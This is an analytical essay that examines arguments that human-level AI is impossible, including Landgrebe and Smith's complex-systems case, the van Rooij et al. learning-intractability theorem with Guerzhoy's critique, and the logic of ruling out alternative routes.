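Rapaport's other main objection is that a machine doesn't need a perfect model of a person. Landgrebe and Smith write that for an AGI doing complex tasks in natural environments, "inexact predictions are insufficient", and that self-driving cars need the kind of reliability that mathematical proof provides. Human drivers don't have that reliability, and Rapaport suggests counting serious accidents instead. By that measure, a car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than people do, even if some are of a kind that no person would cause. Landgrebe and Smith also warn that a machine might respond to an urgent cry for help with a routine question, or fail to understand a pun. Rapaport replies that people do these things too.

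They answered that their argument doesn't depend on perfection. They said we don't understand how even a foraging parrot masters a new situation, so we have no idea how to emulate intelligence "at any level of exactness". They are right that their definition of an adequate model allows for errors, and Rapaport is wrong to take "adequate" to mean "perfect".

But this answer conflicts with what Landgrebe and Smith say elsewhere. In 2023 they wrote that machines can create partial emulations of the human mind, as a weather forecast is a partial emulation of the weather. In their essay on Harris, they explain that machine translation works because its inventors found a logic system close enough to part of what the human language system produces. If emulation comes in degrees, they need to say how good it can get and why it must stop there. Meteorologists can do this for the weather. They have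 extended the useful range of forecasts by about a day per decade, and they estimate from the rate at which errors grow that detailed forecasts will never reach much beyond two weeks. Landgrebe and Smith offer no such estimate for intelligence.

Rapaport also asked what turbulence, one of their favourite examples, has to do with thinking. They replied that the blood vessels that supply the brain are full of turbulence, and that electric currents spread through the brain in turbulent patterns. This doesn't show that a machine would have to reproduce the turbulence in order to think, though it might. Some patients with heart failure live for years with an implanted pump that does much of the heart's work but moves blood in a steady stream instead of beats, often without a detectable pulse.

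### Coping with a complex world

Simon finds another argument in their work. The world is full of complex systems that no computer can model adequately, yet people cope with them. If our brains were computers, we could cope only by modelling these systems adequately. So our brains are not computers.

He asks what "cope" means. If it means doing as well as someone who had adequate models of the weather, the stock market and elections, people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will rain on their street at three o'clock a month from now, and most investors fail to beat the market. But if coping means getting by with rules of thumb, such as packing both an umbrella and suntan lotion, a computer may be able to do it too.

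Landgrebe and Smith replied that they had never put forward this argument, and agreed that it has a flaw. They listed among its false premises, presumably by mistake, their own central claim that some complex systems have no adequate model. Simon does say that the exact formulation is his, but Landgrebe and Smith haven't given up the idea behind it. In 2021 they argued that nobody can design an intelligent agent because it would have to deal with complex systems, which no model fits for long. In 2026 they again concluded that nobody will obtain the models required for cognitive behaviour in non-ergodic environments.

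So Simon's question still needs an answer, and the 2026 paper makes it harder to give one. The paper says that the human brain responds adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, although nobody can model those processes mathematically. If so, a system can respond adequately to something without a mathematical model of it. A thermostat does this on a small scale. It keeps a room at 20 degrees in all kinds of weather, without a forecast, by turning on the heating when the room gets too cold.

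### Mimicking a complex system

Simon answers the argument about emulation by distinguishing between copying a particular brain and making something new of the same type, which here means human-level intelligence. He adds that something can be of this type without resembling a human being. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s. The SP-1200, for example, fitted beats to a coarse grid, so it couldn't reproduce the fine variations in a human drummer's timing. The results sounded mechanical, but they were still music. Anyone who denied this would have to show that the machine lacked something essential to music, and not just to human drumming.

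Landgrebe and Smith answered that a logic system such as ChatGPT can produce output that somewhat resembles a complex system's, but that this doesn't make it a complex system. They are right, but Simon didn't need it to be one, since human-level capability depends only on results. They also said that nobody can engineer a machine that looks after young children in a playground or silences a heckler with a witty reply. These would be good tests, but the claim that no machine can pass them is a prediction based on their argument, so it can't also be evidence for that argument.

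They could draw a better reply from the essay on Harris. Modellers can simulate a typical hurricane because the same laws govern all hurricanes. Trillions of biochemical events take place in the human body every second, and according to Landgrebe and Smith they differ so much between individuals that we couldn't find general laws for them. If thinking depends on these details, there may be no typical case for a programmer to model. But people whose brains differ in countless details learn the same language and arithmetic, which suggests that many of the details don't matter.

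The book also contains a short deductive argument, which Simon quotes. On this argument, every program is a combination of basic computable functions and becomes a process in a logic system, the computer, when it runs, so it can only be a model of a logic system. Simon objects that this confuses a model with what it models. A photograph can depict a river even though the photograph itself is flat and dry.

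He also mentions the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A live square survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead one comes to life if exactly three are. These rules produce patterns so varied that you have to run the game to see what a pattern will do. Landgrebe and Smith deny that the game models a complex system, and they have a point by their definition, since the game never acquires new rules or new kinds of square. But their deductive argument fails even without this example, because nothing in it shows that a model must be the same kind of thing as what it models.

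### What counts as a machine

Stefan Schulz and Janna Hastings object that Landgrebe and Smith think of machines too narrowly. They take the book to mean that a machine's engineers know and intend its outputs, and have a mathematical model to predict and check its behaviour. Perhaps no machine of that sort could be an AGI, but people might make other artefacts, including some that could evolve.

Landgrebe and Smith replied that this definition is not in the book. They define a machine as a logic system that people plan and create to behave in an intended way, though it may not always do so. It must be testable, but the test needn't be mathematical. They gave the example of tyres, saying that there is no mathematical model of how friction slows a car or an aeroplane. They also argued that nobody can make artefacts that evolve, because engineers design every machine using a model with a constant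 phase space.

They are entitled to correct the definition, but the correction weakens their argument more than the criticism did. In 2021 they claimed that any device that works, even one built by trial and error, has or could have a mathematical model. If engineers can make reliable tyres without a model of friction, that claim is false, and so is the principle that engineering always requires a model that predicts the result. Engineers can also build something, test it and change it until it works, which is roughly how people develop neural networks.

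The reply about evolving artefacts also depends on the definition of a machine. If someone made an artefact that was not a logic system, it would not be a machine by that definition, but it might still do what people do.

### What they say about language models

When ChatGPT came out a few months after the book, Landgrebe and Smith said it changed nothing. They describe a large language model as a gigantically long equation. Training adjusts the equation's parameters until it closely approximates which symbols follow which in a large sample of text. To answer a question, the model computes a likely next symbol, adds it to the text and repeats the process. If the question resembles the training text, the answer can be very convincing. If it doesn't, the model may produce wrong dates of birth, or journal articles and "entire valleys in Switzerland" that don't exist.

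Landgrebe and Smith conclude that such a model has no grasp of meaning. Speakers intend to refer to things, but writing their words down preserves only a trace of those intentions, in how the words fit together. A human reader can recover the meaning, but the model has only the trace. Landgrebe and Smith cite Searle, whose argument, like theirs, is about understanding rather than the quality of the answers.

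They also regard a language model as narrow AI, however many subjects it covers, because it can respond only to prompts that relate to its training material, whereas general intelligence has to deal with new situations. They add that after a few exchanges a conversation could have gone in more ways than there are stars in the universe, so nobody could collect enough examples to train a model for real conversation.

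The number of possible conversations does grow this quickly, which is why Block's table is impossible to build. But a trained network isn't a table, and it might learn a general method, such as column addition, from a limited number of sums. We can't tell how far a network can go beyond its training sample just from the fact that the sample was finite, so we have to test it.

### Could a computer simulate the physics of a brain?

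In the first half of their October 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith reply to two theoretical arguments for the possibility of AGI. One starts from physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed a stronger version of the Church–Turing thesis that applies to nature, now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. It states that a universal computing machine operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realizable physical system. An ordinary Turing machine can't do this for quantum systems in the strict sense that Deutsch intended, so his universal machine is a quantum computer. (A digital computer can approximate the results as closely as anyone likes, but may take vastly longer.)

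The brain is a finite physical system. In quantum mechanics, if nothing from outside disturbs a system, you get its state at time t by applying the following operator to its starting state:

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

Here H, the Hamiltonian, sums up the energies of the system's parts and their interactions, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. If the principle is true, a large enough quantum computer given H and the starting state could work out what the brain would do, so a machine could in principle do the same.

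Landgrebe and Smith correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem, although nobody has yet found a physical process that clearly violates it. Their main reply is that nobody could obtain H or the starting state, because a brain contains roughly 10^26 interacting particles and constantly exchanges energy and information with its surroundings. They write that they don't claim a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable even if we knew them, only that we can't obtain the models.

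This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the principle tells us how to build AGI, but it weakens the barrier premise. In the book they put their thesis alongside proofs of mathematical impossibility. Now they allow that a program that does what a brain does might exist, but claim that we could never obtain it, which is close to what Dreyfus thought in 1965. Later in the same section they write that processes nobody can model mathematically are not computable, which again blurs the distinction between a program that cannot exist and one we cannot obtain. The difficulty of measuring 10^26 particles is an obstacle to copying one particular brain, but not to writing or training an equally capable program.

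They add that even an exact simulation of one brain wouldn't predict an open environment. But the brain doesn't do that either, at least not in the sense they require. An exact simulation of a good doctor's brain, connected to suitable eyes, ears and hands, would treat patients as well as the doctor does.

### Could a neural network approximate intelligence?

The other theoretical argument starts from a theorem about neural networks, which George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published in 1989. It applies to networks as simple as this one, which turns a list of input numbers x into an output:

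g(x) = C · σ(A · x + b)

The network multiplies the inputs by numbers (A) and adds others (b). It then applies a fixed function σ to each result and sums the outputs, weighted by C. According to the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs and any margin of error, however small, some network of this form stays within that margin of the function over the whole range, provided σ is not a polynomial.

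The reason is easiest to see if σ is almost a step, close to 0 up to some point and close to 1 after it. Subtracting a step that starts at 3 from one that starts at 2 gives a block of height 1 between 2 and 3. With enough thin blocks of the right heights, a network can follow any continuous curve, as a bar chart does. So if intelligent behaviour is a function from what people have perceived to what they do, it seems that a large enough network could produce it.

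Landgrebe and Smith reply, correctly, that the theorem only shows that a suitable network exists, not that training on finite data will find it. They could have added that the network might be impossibly large. Ten blocks may be enough to approximate a curve that depends on one input, but with 100 inputs and ten divisions of each, the same method needs 10^100 blocks. So the theorem alone shows little more than Block's table did.

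They also object, less convincingly, that the theorem assumes a fixed function on a bounded range, whereas complex systems have open and shifting domains. However much the world changes, a robot's camera sends it the same range of pixel values. A sensible response may depend on everything that has happened so far, but the input can include a record of those events. A function from such records to sensible responses needn't change whenever the world does.

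So the difficulty is finding the function, and here Landgrebe and Smith rely on non-ergodicity. Training looks for a network that makes few errors on a set of n examples. Its average error on them is

R̂ = (sum of the errors on the n examples) ÷ n

But the program's usefulness depends on R, the error to expect on the cases it will meet in use. Statistical theory supports using R̂ as a guide to R if the examples and the later cases come from the same fixed distribution, which roughly means the same mixture of cases. A bank might train a program on loans from years when house prices were rising. The program may do well on other loans from those years but fail when prices fall. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings always shift like this because they are non-ergodic, and that training data are therefore never adequate.

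Non-ergodicity alone doesn't have this effect. In Peters's gamble the players' wealth is non-ergodic, but the coin never changes, and a program could learn the odds and the two factors from a record of a few hundred rounds. Human life does keep changing, and Landgrebe and Smith are right that good results in training then guarantee nothing. But a program may succeed without a guarantee, as people do. A doctor may treat a new disease well because some of what she learned from past patients, such as how infections spread, still holds. Landgrebe and Smith say that intelligence is this ability to respond well to what is new, and that nobody knows how the brain does it. If so, nobody knows that training can't produce a program with the same ability.

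## The argument that learning human behaviour from data is intractable

Landgrebe and Smith give no proof that training can't produce a program with human-level capability, but van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have one in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They assume for the sake of argument that thinking is computation, in which case some program does behave as people do. They argue that nobody could find such a program by learning from examples of human behaviour, because the search would take an astronomical amount of time. In their version of the four-line argument, F is human behaviour, and the barrier is finding the program, not running it.

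### What NP-hard means

Suppose you are writing a guest list for a party, with conditions such as "Ann or Bob or Carol must come" and "Dan must come, or Ann must stay away, or Eve must stay away". At least one option in each condition has to hold. With 100 possible guests there are 2^100 guest lists, or about 10^30. You can check a list against the conditions in a few minutes, but you might have to check an enormous number to find one that works. Computer scientists call this problem Boolean satisfiability, or SAT.

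NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" can be proved with something you can check quickly, such as a guest list. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give you a fast method for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-hard, so a fast way to draw up guest lists would also give you a fast way to find out whether a travelling salesman has a round trip shorter than 1,000 miles. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and if P ≠ NP, none exists.

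### The learning problem

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like or human-level AI from data. Dr Ingenia can draw samples from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation s and a behaviour b that a person might show in it. A string of n binary digits describes the situation, and a string of fixed length describes the behaviour. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the smaller set that people may show in situation s. The samples contain no errors, and Dr Ingenia may use any learning method, including those not yet invented.

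The task is to find a program A, no longer than a given size K, for which

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| ÷ |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the probability of doing so by picking a behaviour at random. A has to beat chance by at least ε(n), and the learning method only has to find such a program with probability at least δ(n). Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, though no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. If situations are 10,000 digits long and d is 1, A only has to be right in one more situation out of every 10,000 than a random choice would be.

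K is the memory Dr Ingenia has available for the program. The permitted programs must include at least something like simple neural networks or logical circuits, and they may all be fast to run, so any difficulty comes from searching for the right one. Van Rooij and colleagues stress that these terms are generous, since real engineers have to use messy data from the internet and want a machine that does much better than chance. They argue that if the problem is intractable even for Dr Ingenia, it must be worse for everyone else.

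### How the proof works

The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. You can draw samples of strings of n binary digits, each labelled 0 or 1. You know that either some fast program of at most k bits gets every label right, or no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin, and you have to say which is true. For strings of 10,000 digits, the advantage permitted in the second case could be as small as 1 in 10^30.

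This sounds easy, because the two cases are so far apart. But Shuichi Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for some thirty years. Van Rooij and her colleagues then show that a fast method for Dr Ingenia's problem would solve this one too:

1. Suppose that Dr Ingenia has a fast learning method, M.
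2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance. Call the strings "situations" and the labels "behaviours", and set K equal to k. There are two behaviours and one is right each time, so chance is one half.
3. Give M samples and let it produce a program.
4. Test the program on fresh samples and count how often it is right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program.
6. If the best program clearly beats chance, answer that a perfect program exists. If not, answer that none does.

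If a perfect program exists, each run of M has a reasonable probability of finding a program that beats chance. Even if only one run in 100 succeeds, the probability that 1,000 runs all fail is about 1 in 23,000. If no program of the permitted size beats chance, M can't produce one however often it runs. The answer in step 6 is therefore almost certainly right. Every step is fast if M is fast, so a fast M would give us a fast method for an NP-hard problem.

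The conclusion assumes that programs can't solve every problem in NP quickly, even if they use randomness and are allowed a small probability of error (NP ⊄ BPP). The assumption has to cover such programs because Hirahara's proof and the procedure above both use random choices. It is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and, like it, widely believed but unproved. Much of computer science rests on similar assumptions, so it would be unreasonable to reject the argument for this reason alone.

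### Whose behaviour?

The problem is in step 2, where the strings and labels can come from any distribution that a program can sample quickly, even one unrelated to people. A method that is excellent at learning human behaviour might be useless on such data. The procedure would then fail, and supposing that the method exists would not lead to a contradiction.

Michael Guerzhoy made this objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024). He points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in human situations in the description of the problem, but is arbitrary in the proof. The appendix to the paper requires a method to work "regardless of the distribution". The proof shows that no fast method can learn everything that a fast program can do. If this is right, it does not rule out a fast method for learning human behaviour in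 particular.

Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out tasks that computers can learn. Every step still works if we replace "human-like intelligence" with "recognizing the images in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled photographs that neural networks learned to classify well in 2012. Van Rooij and her colleagues could answer that intractability concerns what happens as situations grow, whereas ImageNet's photographs are of limited size. But this answer doesn't address Guerzhoy's simpler example of sorting images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. The proof would rule that out too, although it is easy to learn for images of any size.

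The low standard meant to strengthen the theorem exposes the same mistake when it is applied to human behaviour. Suppose the behaviours are typed replies of 20 characters, using only the 26 letters and the space. There are about 4 × 10^28 such strings, nearly all gibberish, so a random choice almost never produces anything a person would type. A program that always types "sorry say that again" will fit at least one conversation in a hundred. It therefore meets Dr Ingenia's standard without learning anything, although van Rooij and her colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet it. They could set a more demanding standard, but they would then need to prove that people's behaviour in particular, and not just some distribution, is too hard to learn.

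### Hard cases and typical cases

NP-hardness concerns the worst case. A fast method has to succeed on every case of the problem, so a few very hard ones are enough to rule it out. *On Worst-Case Learning in Relativized Heuristica* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2021) describes the standard mathematical model of learning, which is worst-case in two ways. The learner must be able to learn every function in some class, and must do so however the examples are distributed.

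The guest list shows how much easier a particular case can be. If every condition offers only two options, such as "Ann or Bob must come", you can start by leaving Ann out. Bob then has to come, which may force someone else to stay away, and so on. If you run into a contradiction, you start again with Ann on the list, and if that fails too, no list works. Once you get through without a contradiction, you can keep those choices and go on to the remaining conditions. You never have to revisit the choices you kept, so even a party with thousands of guests is manageable. With three options in each condition, leaving Ann out may still leave a choice between Bob and Carol, and the choices multiply. Guerzhoy uses this example to explain what is missing from the theorem. Someone who says that a particular guest list is hard to draw up because SAT is NP-hard has to show that it isn't one of the easy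 cases.

Many cases with three or more options are easy in practice too. The difficulty of a case depends more on its structure than on its size. Engineers check the designs of computer chips with programs called SAT solvers, which often handle hundreds of thousands of variables. Yet the same programs can get stuck when checking whether 20 pigeons fit into 19 holes with one pigeon to a hole. This problem has only 380 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, but a solver with no built-in way of counting may have to go through a vast number of arrangements.

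The cases that make Perfect-vs-Chance hard have a peculiar structure. In each, the right labels follow a simple rule, which picks out some of the n digits and gives the label 1 if an odd number of those are 1s. Hirahara notes that it is easy to find a rule that fits the samples. Each sample provides an equation, and a program can solve the equations much as Papert solved x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. The hard part is telling whether the rule can be written as a program of at most k bits.

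A program slightly longer than n bits is always enough for such a rule, because it only has to specify which digits count. So these cases are hard only if k is smaller than n, which means that Dr Ingenia doesn't have enough memory to store the description of one situation. Van Rooij and her colleagues treat memory as a side issue, since an engineer who buys more of it faces the same problem with a larger K. But in these cases a little more memory makes the problem easy. Present language models have far more memory than these cases allow. A prompt of 100,000 words takes up about five million bits, and the largest models take up trillions.

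In other cases, extra memory would not help. Cryptographers use pseudorandom functions, which are fast programs with a secret key whose output looks random to anyone without the key. *A Theory of the Learnable*, the 1984 paper by Leslie Valiant that founded the mathematical study of learning, observed that such functions can't be learned in polynomial time. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) adds that this holds however many samples the learner has. So if modern ciphers are as secure as they seem, no method can learn everything. Van Rooij and her colleagues would need to show that human behaviour resembles a cipher in this respect.

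### What a repair would take

Guerzhoy doesn't claim that human behaviour is easy to learn, and he agrees that nobody has proved that AGI is inevitable. He thinks someone might conceivably repair the proof, but sees serious obstacles.

One problem with the argument is that it needs an exact definition of "human-like". To prove a theorem about the distribution of human behaviour, you have to describe that distribution mathematically, and nobody can. We do know that it has structure. People's chess games contain almost no illegal moves, for example, and photographs of the world look nothing like random dots. This structure makes learning easier, so a proof would have to show that learning is still intractable despite it.

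A defender of the argument might look for the difficulty in some part of human behaviour. Van Rooij and her colleagues mention that a person with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. A clerk could therefore encrypt messages by hand with a secret key, and that behaviour cannot be learned from samples. But a machine can have the clerk's ability without guessing the key. Like another clerk, it only has to be able to encrypt a message with a key it is given. Guerzhoy makes a similar point about data that deliberately leave out a secret, and says that repairing the argument would require finding unlearnable behaviour that is interesting in its own right. He adds that learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps people write down, or a program for the procedure they are following.

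A repair would also have to allow for inductive bias, a learning method's built-in preference for some patterns over others. No method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, but the right bias can decide whether a method succeeds on a particular problem. The networks that did well on ImageNet looked for the same small patterns everywhere in a picture. This suits photographs, because a cat looks much the same in the left corner as in the right. Perhaps some bias suits human behaviour equally well. If thinking is computation, as the theorem assumes, then a child is a learning program, and children learn to talk and behave like the people around them in a few years. Van Rooij and her colleagues could fairly reply that a child starts with a human brain and an engineer doesn't. But that moves the difficulty from learning to finding the right starting point, and the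 theorem doesn't establish how hard that is to find.

Nobody appears to have repaired the proof in this way. In 2026 the journal that had published the theorem also published Guerzhoy's critique. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates the critique in a survey of arguments against language models. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of these arguments amount to the claim that human-level language is computable but can't be learned from a feasible amount of data, and he thinks none of them is close to a proof. Olivia Guest, who co-authored the theorem, has raised a different objection to AI as a model of the mind. In a news item from Radboud University, she compares AI systems to tide tables, which predicted the tides long before anyone could explain them. This is a good reason not to mistake a language model for a theory of psychology, but sailors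 could still use the tables without an explanation of the tides.

Other work asks which distributions are learnable, a more promising question than whether all are. Hirahara and Nanashima have characterized the sources of sequences that an efficient program can learn to predict. Roughly, these are the sources whose output such a program can compress as it goes along, using what it has seen so far to guess what comes next. Written English seems to be at least partly of this kind. If all 27 characters were equally likely at every point, each would take 4.75 bits to store, but language models can predict English well enough for it to be stored in about one bit per character. This shows that human text is very different from the output of a good cipher, but not that language models can learn everything that matters in human behaviour, some of which is never written down.

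### What the theorem would exclude if it stood

If someone repaired the proof and showed that no fast method can learn human behaviour from samples, the result would be stronger than one about emulation. Dr Ingenia's program may work in any way as long as it does what people might do, so the result would also rule out programs that reach human-like behaviour by steps that people don't use, if their makers have only samples to work from.

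Even so, how badly such programs must do depends on the fraction of situations they get wrong, not just the number. Van Rooij and colleagues write that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations". If a situation is described by 1,000 binary digits, there are about 10^301 possible situations. A program that goes wrong in one in a million of them goes wrong in about 10^295, which is exponentially many, but most people would be happy with that error rate.

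The theorem also measures success by resemblance to people. If you ask someone to multiply 48,271 by 90,653 in their head, they will probably decline or get it wrong. A machine that gives the right answer at once fails by Dr Ingenia's standard, because hardly anyone would do that. A chess program that finds winning moves no grandmaster would consider fails in the same way. The paper refers throughout to "human(-like or -level)" cognition, as though a proof about human-like cognition also applied to human-level cognition. To conclude from its theorem that no program can reach human-level capability, the paper needs the only-way premise that a machine can do what people do only by behaving as they do.

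For some abilities that premise is partly true. A machine that comforts the bereaved or chairs a meeting well will mostly do things that a good human comforter or chairman might do. But its makers may have more to go on than samples of human behaviour. The proof runs the learning method inside another procedure, which can supply it only with strings and labels. If a method needs people's answers to questions, studies of their brains or the results of experiments, that procedure can't run it, and the theorem doesn't apply.

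The argument leaves out systems that learn by trial against a goal that can be checked. A program that learns chess by playing against itself can use the rules to check whether it has won, and one that learns to write software can run the software to check whether it works. Neither has to predict what a person would have done. Learning by trial also has worst cases, and some are at least as hard as anything in NP. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved, without assuming that P ≠ NP, that working out who wins from a given position in chess, generalized to boards of any size, takes exponential time. But computers still beat the world champion on the ordinary board, because they don't have to play perfectly to win.

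The theorem also doesn't apply to the evolution of brains, because natural selection had no samples of human behaviour to learn from. It kept whatever survived and reproduced, and over billions of years this produced creatures that talk. Guerzhoy uses this against the broader claim that no physical process could produce human-level language in a feasible amount of time. If that claim were true, he argues, either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth, and he would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP. His own objection to the theorem suggests a less dramatic possibility, that producing creatures that talk may not be one of the hard cases.

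## Whether every other route has been ruled out

Even if all the barriers in the last four sections are real, a program might still reach human-level capability by a route that avoids them. The only-way premise is that no such route exists. The natural way to support it is to list the other routes and show that none of them reaches that level.

### How elimination works

A mechanic with a car that won't start might suspect the battery, the fuel supply or the starter motor. If the battery and the fuel supply are fine, she blames the starter. Her reasoning is good if her list includes every likely cause and she is right about the battery and the fuel. Konstantinou (2022) explains in *Kyle Stanford, "The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives"* that an elimination can be deductive or inductive. The conclusion is certain if the list is certainly complete and the refutations are certain, and otherwise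 it is only probable.

The mechanic can also take out the starter and look at it. If it has burnt out, she needn't finish her list, because one fault is usually enough to explain why a car won't start. No similar check can support the only-way premise. Evidence that people think by means of F isn't evidence against other methods, just as the fact that a car runs on petrol isn't evidence that diesel engines can't work. So the premise can be supported only by ruling out every other method.

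You can rule out every alternative by checking each one or by proving something that applies to all of them. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether anyone could take a walk that crossed each of the city's seven bridges exactly once. Trying every possible order would have settled the question, but the mathematician Leonhard Euler found a general proof that nobody could. A walker who passes through one of the city's four areas of land enters by one bridge and leaves by another, so only the areas where the walk starts and ends can have an odd number of bridges. All four had an odd number, which rules out every such walk, including those that nobody has thought of.

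A defender of the only-way premise can likewise inspect the known approaches one by one or try to prove something about all programs at once.

| Argument | Barrier | Ground for excluding other routes | Inspection or general proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem (Lucas, Penrose) | No program can see all the mathematical truths that an ideal mathematician can | Careful questioning will expose a program that lacks understanding | General proof for the barrier, but only a prediction for the other routes |
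| Relevance (Dreyfus) | No program that people could write has a sense of what matters | Going through everything explicitly takes too long or never ends | Mostly inspection |
| Complex systems (Landgrebe and Smith) | No mathematical model predicts a brain well enough to emulate it | Every machine is a logic system, and logic systems can't deal with new situations | Both |
| Learning from data (van Rooij and colleagues) | No fast method can learn human behaviour from samples | The theorem covers all learning methods, including future ones | General proof, but only about learning from samples |

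Landgrebe and Smith spend much of their book arguing that particular AI projects must fail. Rapaport points out that they make two "only way" claims. One is that emulating the brain is the only way to build an AGI, and the other is that present mathematical methods are the only way to model a complex system. Both claims require them to exclude the alternatives, which a survey of existing projects can't do.

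Inspecting approaches one by one also leaves out combinations. Ten approaches allow 1,013 combinations of two or more. Rapaport suggests combining hand-written rules for common sense with machine learning, and expects neither to be enough alone. Van Rooij and colleagues reply that if engineers could quickly build the parts of a human-like mind and quickly put them together, they could quickly build the whole, which the theorem rules out. That would be a good reply if the theorem applied to human behaviour in particular.

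Rapaport notes that Landgrebe and Smith seem to treat intelligence and the human neurocognitive system as the same thing. Defining intelligence as what that system does rules out every other route to it, but a machine that doesn't meet this definition might still do everything an intelligent person can do.

### Routes that nobody has thought of

In 1850 physicists found that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Newton's theory that light consists of particles predicted the opposite, so the result seemed to prove the rival theory, that light consists of waves. The French physicist Pierre Duhem later asked whether two hypotheses in physics ever exhaust the possibilities. He was right to be cautious, since quantum physics now describes light in a way that fits neither theory.

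The American philosopher Kyle Stanford turned Duhem's question into an argument from history, which he called the problem of unconceived alternatives. Elimination is reliable only if the list includes every plausible option, though it needn't include every logically possible one. Stanford argued that scientists working on fundamental questions have repeatedly failed to think of plausible alternatives to their theories. For example, Charles Darwin supposed that all the parts of a parent's body shed tiny particles, which collect in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. He doesn't seem to have considered that parents might instead pass on material that came from their own parents. Stanford concludes that scientists are probably still overlooking plausible alternatives.

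He accepts that eliminating alternatives works well enough in everyday life. *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* objects that it is unclear which subjects his problem applies to, so we have to ask whether building intelligent machines is more like repairing cars or explaining heredity. Mechanics can make good lists of possible faults because they have seen thousands of cars break down. When Dreyfus and Lucas wrote, people were the only known example of human-level capability, and nobody knew from experience how many ways there might be to achieve it.

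Another reason for caution is that versions of this argument have overlooked possible methods. Descartes considered a machine with a separate arrangement for every situation, but not one that applies the same instructions to many situations. Larson's list of three kinds of inference, even if complete, doesn't cover every way to build a program. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith to someone who argues that the only way to reach the moon is by ladder and that no ladder is long enough. A careful person in the Middle Ages could have correctly ruled out towers and kites too, and still not have thought of the method that eventually worked.

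The philosopher Bas van Fraassen raised a similar problem for inference to the best explanation, in which you accept a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on abduction, he objected that the accepted hypothesis may be only "the best of a bad lot", because the true explanation may not be among those you considered. Some people infer the only-way premise this way from the failures of AI research. They say programs keep falling short because they lack F, and that this explains the failures better than a lack of effort or talent. But a better explanation might be that computers were too slow, that there was too little data, or that nobody has tried the right method.

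You can always make a list complete by adding "none of the above", but according to the encyclopedia, this seldom helps. Such a hypothesis makes no definite predictions, so it is hard to refute or to judge as an explanation. Someone who has excluded nine methods of building an intelligent machine can add "some other method" as the tenth, but can't rule it out by testing it. Landgrebe and Smith claim that even devices not yet invented would be logic systems. This is a general claim about machines, so it needs a general proof.

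Philosophers disagree about how serious van Fraassen's objection is. Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, distinguishes replies that reformulate inference to the best explanation from replies that reject the objection as confused. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, takes the first approach. He would allow the inference only when someone has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, which usually happens fairly late in an inquiry. By this standard, Dreyfus drew his conclusion too early, in 1965, when AI research was about ten years old.

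Another remedy is to draw a more modest conclusion. If one explanation is better than its known rivals, you can infer that it is closer to the truth than they are, without inferring that it is true. Similarly, a critic of AI might conclude that machines modelled on people are more promising than any others proposed so far. That could help someone choosing a research project, but it doesn't imply that no other kind of machine will work.

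### What repeated failure shows

A list of failed methods can give us reason to doubt that any method will work, but it can't prove that none will. If you search every room for your keys and don't find them, you have reason to be less confident that they are in the house, even though you might have missed them.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that some route to human-level capability doesn't involve F, and that each serious attempt has a 10% chance of finding such a route if one exists. Out of 2,000 worlds like this, 1,000 would have a route. Ten independent attempts would all miss it in about 349 of those worlds (0.9^10 ≈ 0.349), and they would also fail in the 1,000 worlds without one. So all ten attempts would fail in about 1,349 worlds, 349 of which have a route. Ten failures therefore lower the chance that a route exists from 50% to about 26%.

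In general, if p is the chance you start with and c is the chance that an attempt finds an existing route, then after n independent failures the chance that there is one is

p(1 − c)^n ÷ [p(1 − c)^n + 1 − p]

This formula assumes that the attempts are independent. If all ten were variants of one method and would succeed or fail together, they would count as one attempt. They would fail in 900 of the 1,000 worlds with a route, so the chance that a route exists would be 900 ÷ 1,900, or about 47%. The table shows how much the assumption of independence affects the result.

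| Failed attempts | Independent, 10% chance each | Independent, 1% chance each | Variants of one method with a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 49% | 47% |
| 10 | 26% | 47% | 47% |
| 20 | 11% | 45% | 47% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 40% | 47% |

The numbers are invented, because nobody knows the real ones, but they show what a critic has to establish. Forty failures are strong evidence if the attempts were varied and each had a good chance of success, but weak evidence if the attempts were much alike or each was unlikely to succeed. A critic who thinks AI researchers are capable therefore has a better case than one who thinks they are foolish. For example, if each attempt had a 50% chance of finding any route that existed, ten independent failures would leave about one chance in a thousand that there is one.

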